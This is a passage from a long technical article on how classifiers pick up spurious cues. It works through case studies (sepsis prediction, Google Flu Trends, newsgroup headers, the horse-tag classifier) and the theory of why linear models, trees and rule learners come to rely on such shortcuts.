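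A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86. When they checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. These results are a reason not to use the new version's AUC to judge how far staff can trust an alert, though they are not evidence of a shortcut.

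By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate how many doctor visits were for flu-like illness. It was attractive because its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

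*Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how Google built it. Google took 50 million common search queries, tested how well each one matched the CDC's past figures, and combined the 45 that matched best. The model itself was a linear regression with a single input:

log-odds that a visit is for flu-like illness = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds that a search is one of the chosen queries)

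A model with two weights has little room to overfit. The risk came from choosing the queries, which was also a form of training. If one irrelevant query in a million matched the CDC's figures closely by chance, 50 million candidates would include 50 of them, enough to fill the whole list. Many other irrelevant queries, such as searches for winter sports and winter holidays, match because they return every winter, as flu does. Data from ordinary flu seasons can't separate a query that follows flu from one that follows the time of year.

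An epidemic outside the usual season could help show whether the model was tracking flu or partly tracking winter. In spring 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1, began spreading. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model did not detect the first wave in the United States. A model that partly tracked winter would be expected to miss it, and David Lazer and colleagues described the original version as partly a detector of winter in *Science* in 2014. But people may also search differently when a pandemic is new, so the missed wave alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

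Google responded by retraining the model. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the updated model dates from September 2009 and used data from the start of the pandemic. It estimated the second wave more successfully.

The model went wrong again in the winter of 2012–13, greatly overestimating the amount of flu and putting the peak three weeks late. Winter queries don't explain this error well, because it occurred in the middle of winter. *Social media* gives two other explanations: flu was prominent in the news, which led people to search for it, and the model couldn't distinguish searches about flu from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. Even a seemingly sensible input, such as a query about flu symptoms, becomes less closely linked to actual illness if healthy people start searching because of a news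 story. Google recalibrated the model again for the following season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

Google Flu Trends became a standard warning about the hubris of big data. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that this reputation is probably undeserved. It calls the study by Lazer and colleagues the most comprehensive account of the model's errors in the United States, but notes that the study followed an unusual season with much larger errors than before, and that Google never gave a reason for ending the service. The failures of 2009 and 2012–13 are well established, but it is unclear how much seasonal queries contributed to either.

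### Newsgroup headers

Researchers often try out text classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 posts from 20 internet discussion groups of the early 1990s. The model has to work out which group each post came from. This is supposed to test whether it can recognize a topic from the words people use.

One of the usual models for the task is naive Bayes, the same kind of model as the "simple Bayes" method in the pneumonia project. It learns how common each word is in each group, then gives a new post a score for every group:

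score(group) = ln P(group) + n₁ ln P(word₁ | group) + n₂ ln P(word₂ | group) + …

Here P(group) is the share of training posts that came from the group, n₁ is the number of times the first word occurs in the new post, and P(word₁ | group) is how often that word occurs in the group's training posts. The model assigns the post to the group with the highest score. It is easy to read because anyone can list the words that favour one group over another.

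For many classifiers that sort newsgroup posts by topic, "nntp", "posting" and "host" are among the most informative words. They come from the header line NNTP-Posting-Host, which identifies the computer that sent the message and is more common in some groups than in others. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a change to the code of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives this explanation and adds that signatures often identify the writer, and therefore the group. These cues would not help a classifier recognize topics outside these newsgroups in 1993.

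Naive Bayes is especially vulnerable to a cue like this because it treats every word as separate evidence. To use invented figures, suppose each of the three words is three times as common in a group about space as in one about religion. The words always appear together in the header, so seeing all three is about as informative as seeing one, and the odds in favour of space should rise about threefold. Naive Bayes instead multiplies 3 by 3 by 3 and raises the odds 27-fold.

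scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* demonstrates what happens without these cues. It trains naive Bayes on complete posts from a selection of the groups, then tests it on posts with no headers, signatures or quotations from earlier messages. The measure is the F-score, which combines precision P (the share of posts assigned to a group that belong there) with recall R (the share of the group's posts that the model finds) as 2PR / (P + R), averaged over the groups. A perfect score is 1. The classifier loses a lot of its score and ends up at 0.77.

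Removing the same material from the training posts makes the score fall further. This is a little surprising, because a model trained without headers has to learn from the words of the message, which should prepare it better for a test without headers. A likely reason is that the filter also removes useful text, such as the subject line in the header and quoted messages, which are usually on the same topic as the post. The drop in the score therefore overstates how much the model relied on spurious cues.

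Users can now remove all three kinds of text, but the library leaves them in by default. Its current example, *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, warns that this text can make the problem "too easy".

### The horse classifier

The cue in the horse case was a small line of text naming a picture's source. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, a leading method before deep networks became dominant. Both models recognize objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark whose 2007 edition has 9,963 images. The Fisher vector method produces a long list of numbers measuring how the small patches of an image differ from typical patches, and a conventional classifier then uses those numbers to label the image. Both models had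 excellent test scores on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

Although the Fisher vector classifier isn't a deep network, nobody can read it in the way one can read a short rule list, because its inputs are thousands of patch statistics with no obvious meaning. The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which parts of a picture it relied on. The method starts with the model's score for "horse" and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs to each step in proportion to what they contributed:

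Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share of the score that has reached unit j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit holds 10 points and two earlier units contributed 3 and 2 to it, they receive 6 and 4 points. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score. A heat map of the shares shows where in the image the evidence came from.

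For certain horse pictures, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heat map highlighted a source tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures and on hardly any other pictures. Users of the benchmark had not noticed, since few people look through thousands of training images. The test score did not reveal the problem either, because the horse pictures in the test set had the tags too.

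A heat map alone might mislead, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also altered the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened so much that it could fail to recognize the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag made almost no difference to the deep network.

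The source tag is missing from four fifths of the horse pictures, so the classifier must also have used other cues to recognize horses. To find them, the researchers used spectral relevance analysis, which automatically groups similar heat maps. They found four patterns. In one, the classifier used the horse and its rider. In another, it used wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of horse riding. In the other two, it used the source tag, in upright pictures and in wide ones.

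Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the classifier would probably not detect horses in the real world. That seems too strong, since one of the four patterns involves the horse, though the classifier might well miss a horse without a rider or a fence. The tag could be so influential despite being uncommon because a picture with it was nearly certain to show a horse.

The deep network also relied on a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of other pictures. For photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its answers. The researchers missed this shortcut when they inspected heat maps by eye for all 20 categories, and found it only when they grouped the maps by computer.

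Either the deep network's depth or its earlier training could explain why it ignored the tag in the horse pictures, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The network was *pretrained*, meaning that it had already learned to recognize objects in another collection of images before the researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC. It probably already had features that respond to animals, which it could easily use instead of the tag. The Fisher vector classifier had no comparable pretraining.

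The two models may have been trained on different photographs. The Fisher vector classifier used the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, but the network the researchers link to was trained on the 2012 edition. If tags were rarer in the 2012 edition, the network would have been less likely to learn them.

Because the padding was a by-product of preparing pictures for the network, the comparison also doesn't show whether the Fisher vector classifier would have ignored it if given the same padded images. Later papers report other deep networks that do use the horse tag, so depth doesn't protect a model from this cue.

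The comparison shows that a classical model and a deep network can both score well on the same benchmark while relying on different spurious cues, but it can't show which kind of model is more prone to them. A fairer experiment would train both on the same padded photographs, without pretraining the network. It would also help to train a linear classifier on the features of the pretrained network. If that classifier also ignored the tag, the pretrained features would explain why the network ignored it, rather than the depth of the part that learned about horses.

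## Why does a linear model put weight on a spurious cue?

A linear model relies on a cue whenever the cue's weight is not zero. The most familiar reason for a nonzero weight is that the cue makes predictions more accurate. Theoretical work has identified other reasons, some of which apply even when the core feature fully determines the label.

### The cue adds information

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with two inputs and a numerical label. With every random part set to a variance of 1, it is:

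X₁ = a random number with mean 0

Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ is the core feature, Y is the label and X₂ is the cue. For example, X₁ could be the severity of an infection, Y how ill the patient becomes, and X₂ the number of tests doctors order after seeing how ill the patient is.

*Least squares*, the standard way to fit a linear model to a numerical label, picks the weights a and b that minimize the average of (Y − aX₁ − bX₂)². The best weights satisfy one equation for each input:

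a × Var(X₁) + b × Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(X₁, Y), which comes to a + b = 1

a × Cov(X₁, X₂) + b × Var(X₂) = Cov(X₂, Y), which comes to a + 3b = 2

Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The solution is a = b = 1/2. X₁ doesn't contain the noise in Y, while X₂ contains it but adds noise of its own, so averaging them gives a better estimate than using either alone. The mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1.0 using only X₁.

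The averaged prediction gets much worse if the link between Y and X₂ changes:

| Link between cue and label | Error with weights 1/2 and 1/2 | Error with X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ = Y + noise, as in training | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| X₂ has the same variance but nothing to do with Y | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| X₂ = −Y + noise | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Predicting zero for every case would give an error of 2.0. Once the cue reverses, the fitted model is worse than having no model.

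More data doesn't help, because a larger sample brings the weights closer to 1/2, not to the safer values of 1 and 0. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove for a family of linear and polynomial models that empirical risk minimization keeps using the cue even with infinite data if the cue is an effect of the label, as here, or shares a hidden cause with it. In their experiments with coloured handwritten digits, empirical risk minimization did badly on both kinds of cue at every sample size. More data does lead to the right rule under *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between the inputs and the label does not.

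The cue can take nearly all the weight. In the general version of the example, X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², while the noise in the cue still has variance 1. The weights are then 1/(σ² + 1) for the core feature and σ²/(σ² + 1) for the cue. With σ² = 10, the core feature gets 1/11 and the cue 10/11, even though only the core feature helps to cause the label. The cue gets more weight because it tracks the label with less noise. Antibiotic orders may have had a similar advantage in the first Epic Sepsis Model, since they record a conclusion a doctor has already reached.

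Logistic regression behaves in the same way. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and that the core feature and the cue each equal the label plus independent noise. The best possible prediction is:

log-odds of +1 = 2 × core / (variance of core noise) + 2 × cue / (variance of cue noise)

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that the cue stops mattering as the noise in the core feature shrinks to zero. This explanation therefore applies to noisy problems, such as predicting who will die of pneumonia, but not to problems where the core feature fully determines the answer.

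The asthma weight in the pneumonia models is probably an example of this. Asthmatics died less often, and whatever the reason, asthma seems to have carried information about survival that the other inputs did not.

### A ridge penalty moves weight onto the cue

Now suppose that the label depends only on the core feature, plus noise, and that the cue is merely correlated with the core feature. A model that knows the core feature gains nothing from the cue. In this setting, Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, compare ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which minimizes:

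average of (label − prediction)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Developers choose λ, the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, least squares finds the true weights plus an error that comes only from noise in the labels. The cue's true weight is zero, and the error averages to zero over many possible training sets. Any one training set may still give the cue some weight by chance, but Bombari and Mondelli prove that the resulting reliance is tiny when there are many inputs and far more cases than inputs.

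A linear model trained with a penalty on the sum of squared weights systematically puts weight on the cue. If the cue is an exact copy of the core feature, a weight of 1 on the core feature alone adds 1² = 1 to the sum. A weight of 1/2 on each gives the same predictions but adds only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the cue is an imperfect copy, moving weight onto it makes the predictions slightly worse, but the reduction in the penalty can more than make up for that.

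To measure reliance, Bombari and Mondelli swap the core feature for one from an unrelated case, keep the cue, and check whether the prediction still goes with the original label:

C = Cov( prediction from [unrelated core feature, original cue], original label )

In the paper's illustration, a truck replaces the boat in a picture with a blue background, and the background stays the same. If the model's output still leans towards "boat", only the background can be responsible. A model that doesn't use the cue has C = 0.

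As a worked example, let the core feature and the cue each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the label be the core feature plus noise. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives:

| Penalty λ | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue | Reliance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

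C rises, peaks near λ = 0.44 and then falls, but the fall is not much of an improvement. At λ = 10 the cue has almost as much weight as the core feature, and C is low only because the heavy penalty shrinks all the predictions towards zero.

For any number of inputs, Bombari and Mondelli prove that C is close to

θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

when there are many inputs and a comparable number of cases. Here θ is the list of true weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of every input and the covariance of every pair. I is the identity matrix, P keeps the cue's part and sets the rest to zero, and τ is an effective penalty that is larger than λ when data are limited and approaches λ as they grow. With two inputs of variance 1, a correlation of α and unlimited data, the formula reduces to:

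C = α²λ / ((1 + λ)² − α²)

The covariance matters partly because it determines how much the cue still varies once the core feature is known, which is 1 − α² in the two-input example. The smaller this remaining variation, the better the cue can substitute for the core feature. At λ = 0.1, C is 0.20 for a correlation of 0.9 but only 0.03 for a correlation of 0.5.

The weight also depends on how the cue's own variation is distributed. A blue background consists of many pixels that change together, so most of its variance lies in a few directions. A small weight on each pixel, all with the same sign, is enough to detect the colour, and small weights incur little penalty. Bombari and Mondelli define a "simple" feature as one whose variance is concentrated in this way. They tested this definition on 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks by *whitening* the backgrounds to different degrees, transforming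 them so that they varied more equally in every direction. The more they whitened the backgrounds, the less the regression relied on them.

Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model chosen this way still relies somewhat on the spurious cue. As λ increases from zero, the test loss first falls and then rises, while C rises from the start. If there are enough cases per input, and the core inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the λ that minimizes the test loss is in the range where C is positive and still rising.

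The proof does not establish how much the model relies on the cue at that point, and the amount may be small. The proof also assumes squared error and inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, although experiments with coloured digits showed the same pattern. A penalty meant to prevent overfitting can create a shortcut that the model would not have had without it.

### Wide margins can favour the cue

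In many tasks, particularly with text and images, a model has so many inputs that some weighted sum classifies every training case correctly. Logistic regression then has no best set of weights, because doubling the weights in that sum makes every prediction more confident and lowers the log-loss.

Training still favours some weight directions over others. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the weighted sum is f(x), the *margin* of a case is y × f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The usual training method is gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Under fairly general conditions, the weights gradually approach the direction of those of the *max-margin classifier*, the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. This classifier separates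 the classes with a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest cases.

One might expect such a classifier to ignore a cue whenever the core feature is perfect. Nagarajan and colleagues show that in the simplest case it does. Let the core feature equal the label and let the cue be +1 or −1, usually but not always matching the label. There are two requirements:

core weight + cue weight ≥ 1, for cases where the cue is right

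core weight − cue weight ≥ 1, for cases where the cue is wrong

The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the cue. These weights are the same whether the cue is right 60% or 99% of the time, because the max-margin classifier depends on where the cases lie, not on how many lie at each point.

But real core features vary in strength. Some handwritten digits are clear and others are barely legible, and a large sample contains more of the hard ones. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate digits by their shapes grew with the number of training examples. The cue is right in most examples, so this majority contains more hard examples than the minority where the cue is wrong. They call this imbalance a *geometric skew*.

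Take an invented case in which the hardest majority example has a core value of only 0.2 in the direction of its label, while every minority example has a core value of 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hard example a margin of 1, so its sum of squares is 25. If it can use the cue as well, the requirements are:

0.2 × core weight + cue weight ≥ 1

core weight − cue weight ≥ 1

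The smallest solution has weights of 5/3 on the core feature and 2/3 on the cue, with a sum of squares of about 3.2. If the cue later reverses, the classifier still gets clear examples right, but it gives the hard example a score of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and misclassifies it.

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the minority by the core feature, divided by the size needed to separate everyone. The size of a set of weights is the square root of its sum of squares. For a cue of ±1, and leaving out some technical conditions,

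1 − 2√r ≤ weight on cue ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. If r is close to 1, the upper bound is close to zero and the classifier hardly uses the cue. The lower bound is not positive when r is above 1/4, so the result guarantees reliance on the cue only when the minority is much easier to separate than the whole.

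They also tested a max-margin classifier that sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, with an added cue that imitated a background colour. They varied the cue's correlation with the label in training from none to perfect, and in testing the cue always indicated the wrong class. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. Missing information can't explain this drop, because the digits' shapes were enough to separate the classes.

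### Training stops before the cue's weight fades

Training moves a linear model toward the max-margin classifier but may stop long before reaching it. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the model can then still have weight on the cue, even in the simple case above, where the max-margin classifier gives it none.

At the start, all cases have the same loss, so the first step counts them equally. If the cue is right in a share p of cases, this step raises the cue weight by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times as much as the core weight. A cue that is right 90% of the time therefore gets 80% as much weight as the core feature. Later steps could correct this, but they get smaller as the loss falls.

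With the exponential loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like the log-loss here, the cue's weight settles at ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), or 1.1 for p = 0.9. The core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. At time 1,000 the core weight is about 6.4, and the cue's weight is 17% of that. At time 1,000,000 the core weight is about 13.3, and the cue's weight is still 8% of it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the cue's weight to the core weight also falls in proportion to 1 / ln(time) in a wider class of tasks without a geometric skew. The cue's influence fades more slowly when it predicts the label better in training.

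They call this a *statistical skew* because it depends on how many cases there are of each kind. Copying every majority case ten times increases the statistical skew but leaves the geometric skew unchanged.

On its own, this effect may cause few errors. In the example, the core weight is always larger than the cue weight, so the model gets every case right even after the cue reverses. At time 1,000, it would fail only if the reversed cue were also about six times as strong as it was in training. Errors are more likely when the core feature is weak, because even a small weight on the cue can then determine the prediction.

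### Memorizing the exceptions

A model can do much worse if it also has inputs that are pure noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed data with 300 inputs per case:

inputs = [10 × cue, label, 298 random numbers]

The second input gives the label exactly, so a model could classify every case correctly by using it alone. The cue matches the label in 90% of the training cases and is scaled up by a factor of 10. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with the log-loss on 1,000 of these cases, then tested it on 1,000 new ones, where the cue matched the label in only 10%.

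The model got 100% of the training cases right but fewer than 40% of the test cases. It was right about 90% of the time where the cue was right and about 30% where the cue was wrong. The final training loss was around 0.000000001, so training had not got stuck at a high loss.

A model that relies mainly on the cue should get about 100 of the training cases wrong, but this one got them right by memorizing their noise. With 298 random numbers, each case has a nearly unique pattern, and a model can give weight to the patterns of the exceptions. This doesn't help with new exceptions, which have different patterns.

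Puli and colleagues explain why the max-margin classifier can use this strategy by comparing the sizes of the weights. Using only the exact input requires a weight of 1, for a sum of squares of 1. The cue is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin wherever the cue is right, and its square is only 0.01. The exceptions then have a margin of −1, and the noise inputs have to add 2 to bring it up to 1.

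To correct the exceptions, the proof multiplies each exception's noise by its label, adds up the results and uses a scaled-down version as the noise weights. Each exception's noise pattern matches these weights strongly, and the match grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs. Other cases match only by chance, and their matches grow with the square root of that number. With many noise inputs, the model can therefore correct the exceptions with little effect on the other cases. The sum of squares of the noise weights is roughly 4 × (exceptions) / (noise inputs). For 10 exceptions and 800 noise inputs, that is 0.05, or somewhat more after allowing for chance matches, which is still far below 1.

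Their Theorem 1 states when the cue must win. Let n be the number of training cases, k the number of exceptions, d the number of inputs and B the scale of the cue. For constants C₁ and C₂, and a large enough n, the conditions are:

k < n/10

d ≥ C₁ × k × log(3n)

B > C₂ × √(d/k)

In words, exceptions must be few, inputs must be plentiful compared with exceptions, and the cue must be large. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin classifier then has

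B × (weight on cue) > weight on exact input

so it gets at least half of all new exceptions wrong. The number of inputs can be smaller than the number of training cases, provided exceptions are rare enough. Having more cases than inputs, a common safeguard against overfitting, is therefore no guarantee against this failure.

The theorem does not fully explain the experiment. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 cases, k × log(3n) is about 800, but the model had only 300 inputs. The noise weights used in the proof would also have a sum of squares of about 1.3, more than the 1 needed for the exact input alone. A different mixture of cue and noise could still have a smaller sum of squares. Slow training may also have contributed, since scaling up the cue makes the model learn it sooner. The experiment shows that ordinary logistic regression can fail in this way, but it is less clear how much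 of the failure comes from the max-margin classifier itself.

The cue's scale seems to matter. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a similar artificial data set and also finds that the classifier relies on the large cue for most cases and on noise inputs for the rest. After the researchers whitened all the inputs, which removed the differences in scale, the max-margin classifier put most of its weight on the core feature.

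A ridge penalty discourages memorizing noise, but it does not solve the problem here. In a version with 800 inputs, Puli and colleagues found that a very small penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, no better than guessing, and larger penalties made accuracy worse than it was with no penalty. Limiting the size of the weights favours whichever input does the most to fit the training data with a small weight, and here that input is the cue.

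Margins probably don't explain the asthma weight. The pneumonia models had 46 inputs for thousands of patients, and no weighted sum of them could perfectly separate the patients who died from those who lived. Margins are a more plausible explanation for models such as the horse classifier, which had thousands of inputs and a cue that was almost never wrong when it appeared.

### Large groups outweigh small ones

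Wide margins are only part of the reason a linear model puts weight on a spurious cue. Puli and colleagues propose losses that discourage margins from growing too large. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a linear model can still favour the cue, because most of the training cases belong to groups in which the cue is right.

They study linear neural networks, which pass inputs through several layers but still compute a weighted sum of the inputs. Their data form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the cases, and its centre μₖ lies at a distance ‖μₖ‖ from zero. Cases scatter around the centre with variance σₖ². If the centres lie at right angles to each other and training minimizes squared error, the size of the weight on the direction of cluster k is:

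wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

where s² is the average scatter over all the clusters. When s² is zero, the share πₖ cancels out and a cluster's size makes no difference. When s² is positive, larger clusters get larger weights.

For example, suppose a core feature and a cue each have centres at +1 or −1. The core feature's centre always matches the label, and the cue's matches it 90% of the time. The model is then the sum of two parts. One part fits the majority by adding the core feature and the cue, with strength 0.9 / (s² + 1.8). The other fits the minority by subtracting the cue from the core feature, with strength 0.1 / (s² + 0.2). The core feature's weight is the sum of the two strengths, and the cue's weight is the first minus the second.

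| Scatter s² | Strength of majority part | Strength of minority part | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The two parts are equally strong and the cue cancels out unless there is scatter, which makes the majority part stronger and leaves some of the cue.

The model also learns the majority part sooner. Lim and colleagues show that the remaining error in each direction shrinks like e^(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the step size, and λ is the direction's *eigenvalue*, here the average squared size of the data along it. (This λ is not the ridge penalty.) In the example with s² = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.9 for the majority direction and 0.3 for the minority direction, so the model learns the majority direction about six times as fast. Stopping early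 would therefore leave more weight on the cue than the table shows.

Controlling the margins doesn't remove this effect. Lim and colleagues analyse a method that controls them by adding a penalty of (λ/2) × f(x)² to the log-loss. As the penalty grows, the model's outputs shrink, and for small outputs the log-loss is nearly a straight line. A straight line plus a squared term is a squared error, so the boundary between the classes approaches the least-squares boundary, which already favours the majority.

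Puli and colleagues used the same penalty on their 300-input data but reached 100% test accuracy. Their core feature equals the label exactly, with no scatter, so least squares can fit every case perfectly without the cue. In the data that Lim and colleagues study, every input has scatter, and the cue helps the model bring its outputs closer to +1 or −1.

This cause is therefore closely related to the first, since the cue reduces the average squared error. In the worked example, the cue seriously harms accuracy only when it also carries useful information. With s² = 0.1, the core feature alone would classify 99.9% of cases correctly, and the fitted model still classifies about 99.5% correctly after the cue reverses to match the label in only 10% of cases. With s² = 1, the cue raises accuracy from 84% to 89% while the link holds, but accuracy drops to 67% when the link reverses. Other arrangements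 of clusters could behave differently, and the theory covers only linear networks and bell-shaped clusters.

### Which causes vanish with unlimited data?

Reliance on a spurious cue that comes from a geometric skew or from memorized noise disappears with enough data from the same source, provided the number of inputs stays fixed and the core feature keeps the two classes a fixed distance apart. With that much data, the minority contains examples as hard as any in the majority. There are also too many exceptions for any set of noise weights to correct, so the model can give every case a good margin only by using the core feature.

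In ridge regression, whether more data removes the reliance on a spurious cue depends on the penalty, λ. A developer who retunes λ as the data grow will choose smaller values, and the reliance will shrink towards zero. If λ stays fixed, the reliance remains even with unlimited data, as in the worked example above.

More data does not remove a statistical skew, because a larger sample contains the same share of exceptions. Longer training reduces the skew, but very slowly. The advantage of large groups also remains with more data, since Lim and colleagues derived it for very large samples. That advantage would disappear if there were no scatter or if the groups were the same size.

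More data of the same kind also can't remove the weight on a cue that adds information, such as X₂ in the first example. A million more pneumonia records from the same hospitals would make the estimate of the asthma weight more precise, but the weight probably would not shrink to zero.

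## How do trees and rule lists pick up a spurious cue?

A decision tree splits on one input at a time and can usually include only a few, whereas a linear model can give some weight to every input. A spurious cue that predicts slightly better than any single core feature can therefore determine the tree's whole prediction, even when the core features together would predict better.

### How a tree chooses its splits

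Most programs that grow trees are *greedy*. They find the single test that best separates the labels, split the data by the result, and repeat the search inside each branch. They never change an earlier choice.

A common measure of how well a test separates the labels is *Gini impurity*. For a group in which a share p of the patients are ill and the rest are healthy, it is:

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

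Gini impurity is the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. It is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if the group is split evenly between two labels. For each possible test, the program averages the impurity of the two branches, weighted by their size, and picks the test with the lowest average. Some programs instead use entropy, another measure of how mixed a group is.

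Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 500 ill and 500 healthy. A spurious cue is right for 85% of them, so it is "yes" for 425 of the ill patients and 75 of the healthy ones. Three true signs of the illness, A, B and C, are each right for 80%. Within each group, the four inputs are unrelated to each other.

A split on the cue gives an average impurity of 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and a split on any of the signs gives 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The tree splits first on the cue. This is what happens next in the "yes" branch:

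| Patients in the branch | Ill | Healthy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue yes | 425 | 75 | Ill |
| Cue yes, A yes | 340 | 15 | Ill |
| Cue yes, A no | 85 | 60 | Ill |
| Cue yes, A no, B yes | 68 | 12 | Ill |
| Cue yes, A no, B no | 17 | 48 | Healthy |

The program splits on A because this lowers the impurity from 0.255 to 0.198, but the split changes no predictions, since both new groups still contain more ill patients than healthy ones. The same happens in the "no" branch with ill and healthy swapped, so a tree with two levels of tests predicts by the cue alone. The tree needs a third level before two signs together can reverse the prediction based on the cue.

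| Model | Accuracy while the cue is right 85% of the time | Accuracy if the cue becomes right only 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 1 or 2 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Tree of depth 3 (cue and two signs) | 91.2% | 68.8% |
| Tree of depth 4 (cue and all three signs) | 92.0% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote of the three signs | 89.6% | 89.6% |

The fourth level makes the tree slightly more accurate on the original data and much less accurate after the reversal. At depth three, the tree predicts against the cue when two signs contradict it. At depth four, the tree also tests the third sign. If that sign agrees with the cue, it cancels one of the two opposing signs, and the remaining one is weaker evidence than the cue. The tree therefore follows the cue unless all three signs contradict it.

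### Small trees favour one strong input

The majority vote of the signs predicts better than the cue, but a tree must be much larger to express it. A tree that follows the cue needs only one test and two *leaves*, the end points where a tree makes its predictions. A majority vote needs at least six leaves with three signs, 20 with five, and 252 with nine. A logistic regression can express any of these votes by giving each sign the same weight.

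A limit on size therefore favours a single strong cue over evidence spread across several inputs. Small datasets have a similar effect even without an explicit limit, because each split leaves less data for the next. With 1,000 patients, a tree of depth three has an average of only 125 per leaf, and another level would reduce that further.

Developers have good reasons to keep trees and rules short. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, compared several learners on three medical datasets from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. On the lymphatic system dataset, their own rule learner did best with its strictest setting, using about 12 tests and classifying 82% of new patients correctly. A learner that tried to fit every training case used 76 tests and was right for 76%. When the task was to predict whether breast cancer would return, pruning a tree from 112 nodes to 44 raised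 its accuracy from 62% to 68%.

In these experiments, the simpler model was usually about as accurate as the larger one, or more accurate. But the researchers picked the test patients at random from each dataset, so although the results show that short models avoid overfitting, they don't show whether those models avoid shortcuts.

### How a rule learner adds rules

CN2, the rule learner that Clark and Niblett introduced, starts with an empty condition that covers every case. It tries adding each possible test, keeps the most promising candidates (up to 15 in their experiments), and tries extending those in turn. For each candidate it calculates the entropy of the cases that the rule covers, which for two labels is:

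entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A lower score is better, and 0 means all the covered cases have the same label. CN2 adds the best candidate to the end of its list, removes the cases that rule covers, and searches for another rule using only the remaining cases. When it finds no more good rules, it adds a default rule that predicts the most common label.

In the invented example, the best rule with one test uses the cue, which gives an entropy of 0.61, compared with 0.72 for a sign. The best rule with two tests uses the cue and a sign, which gives an entropy of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for two signs.

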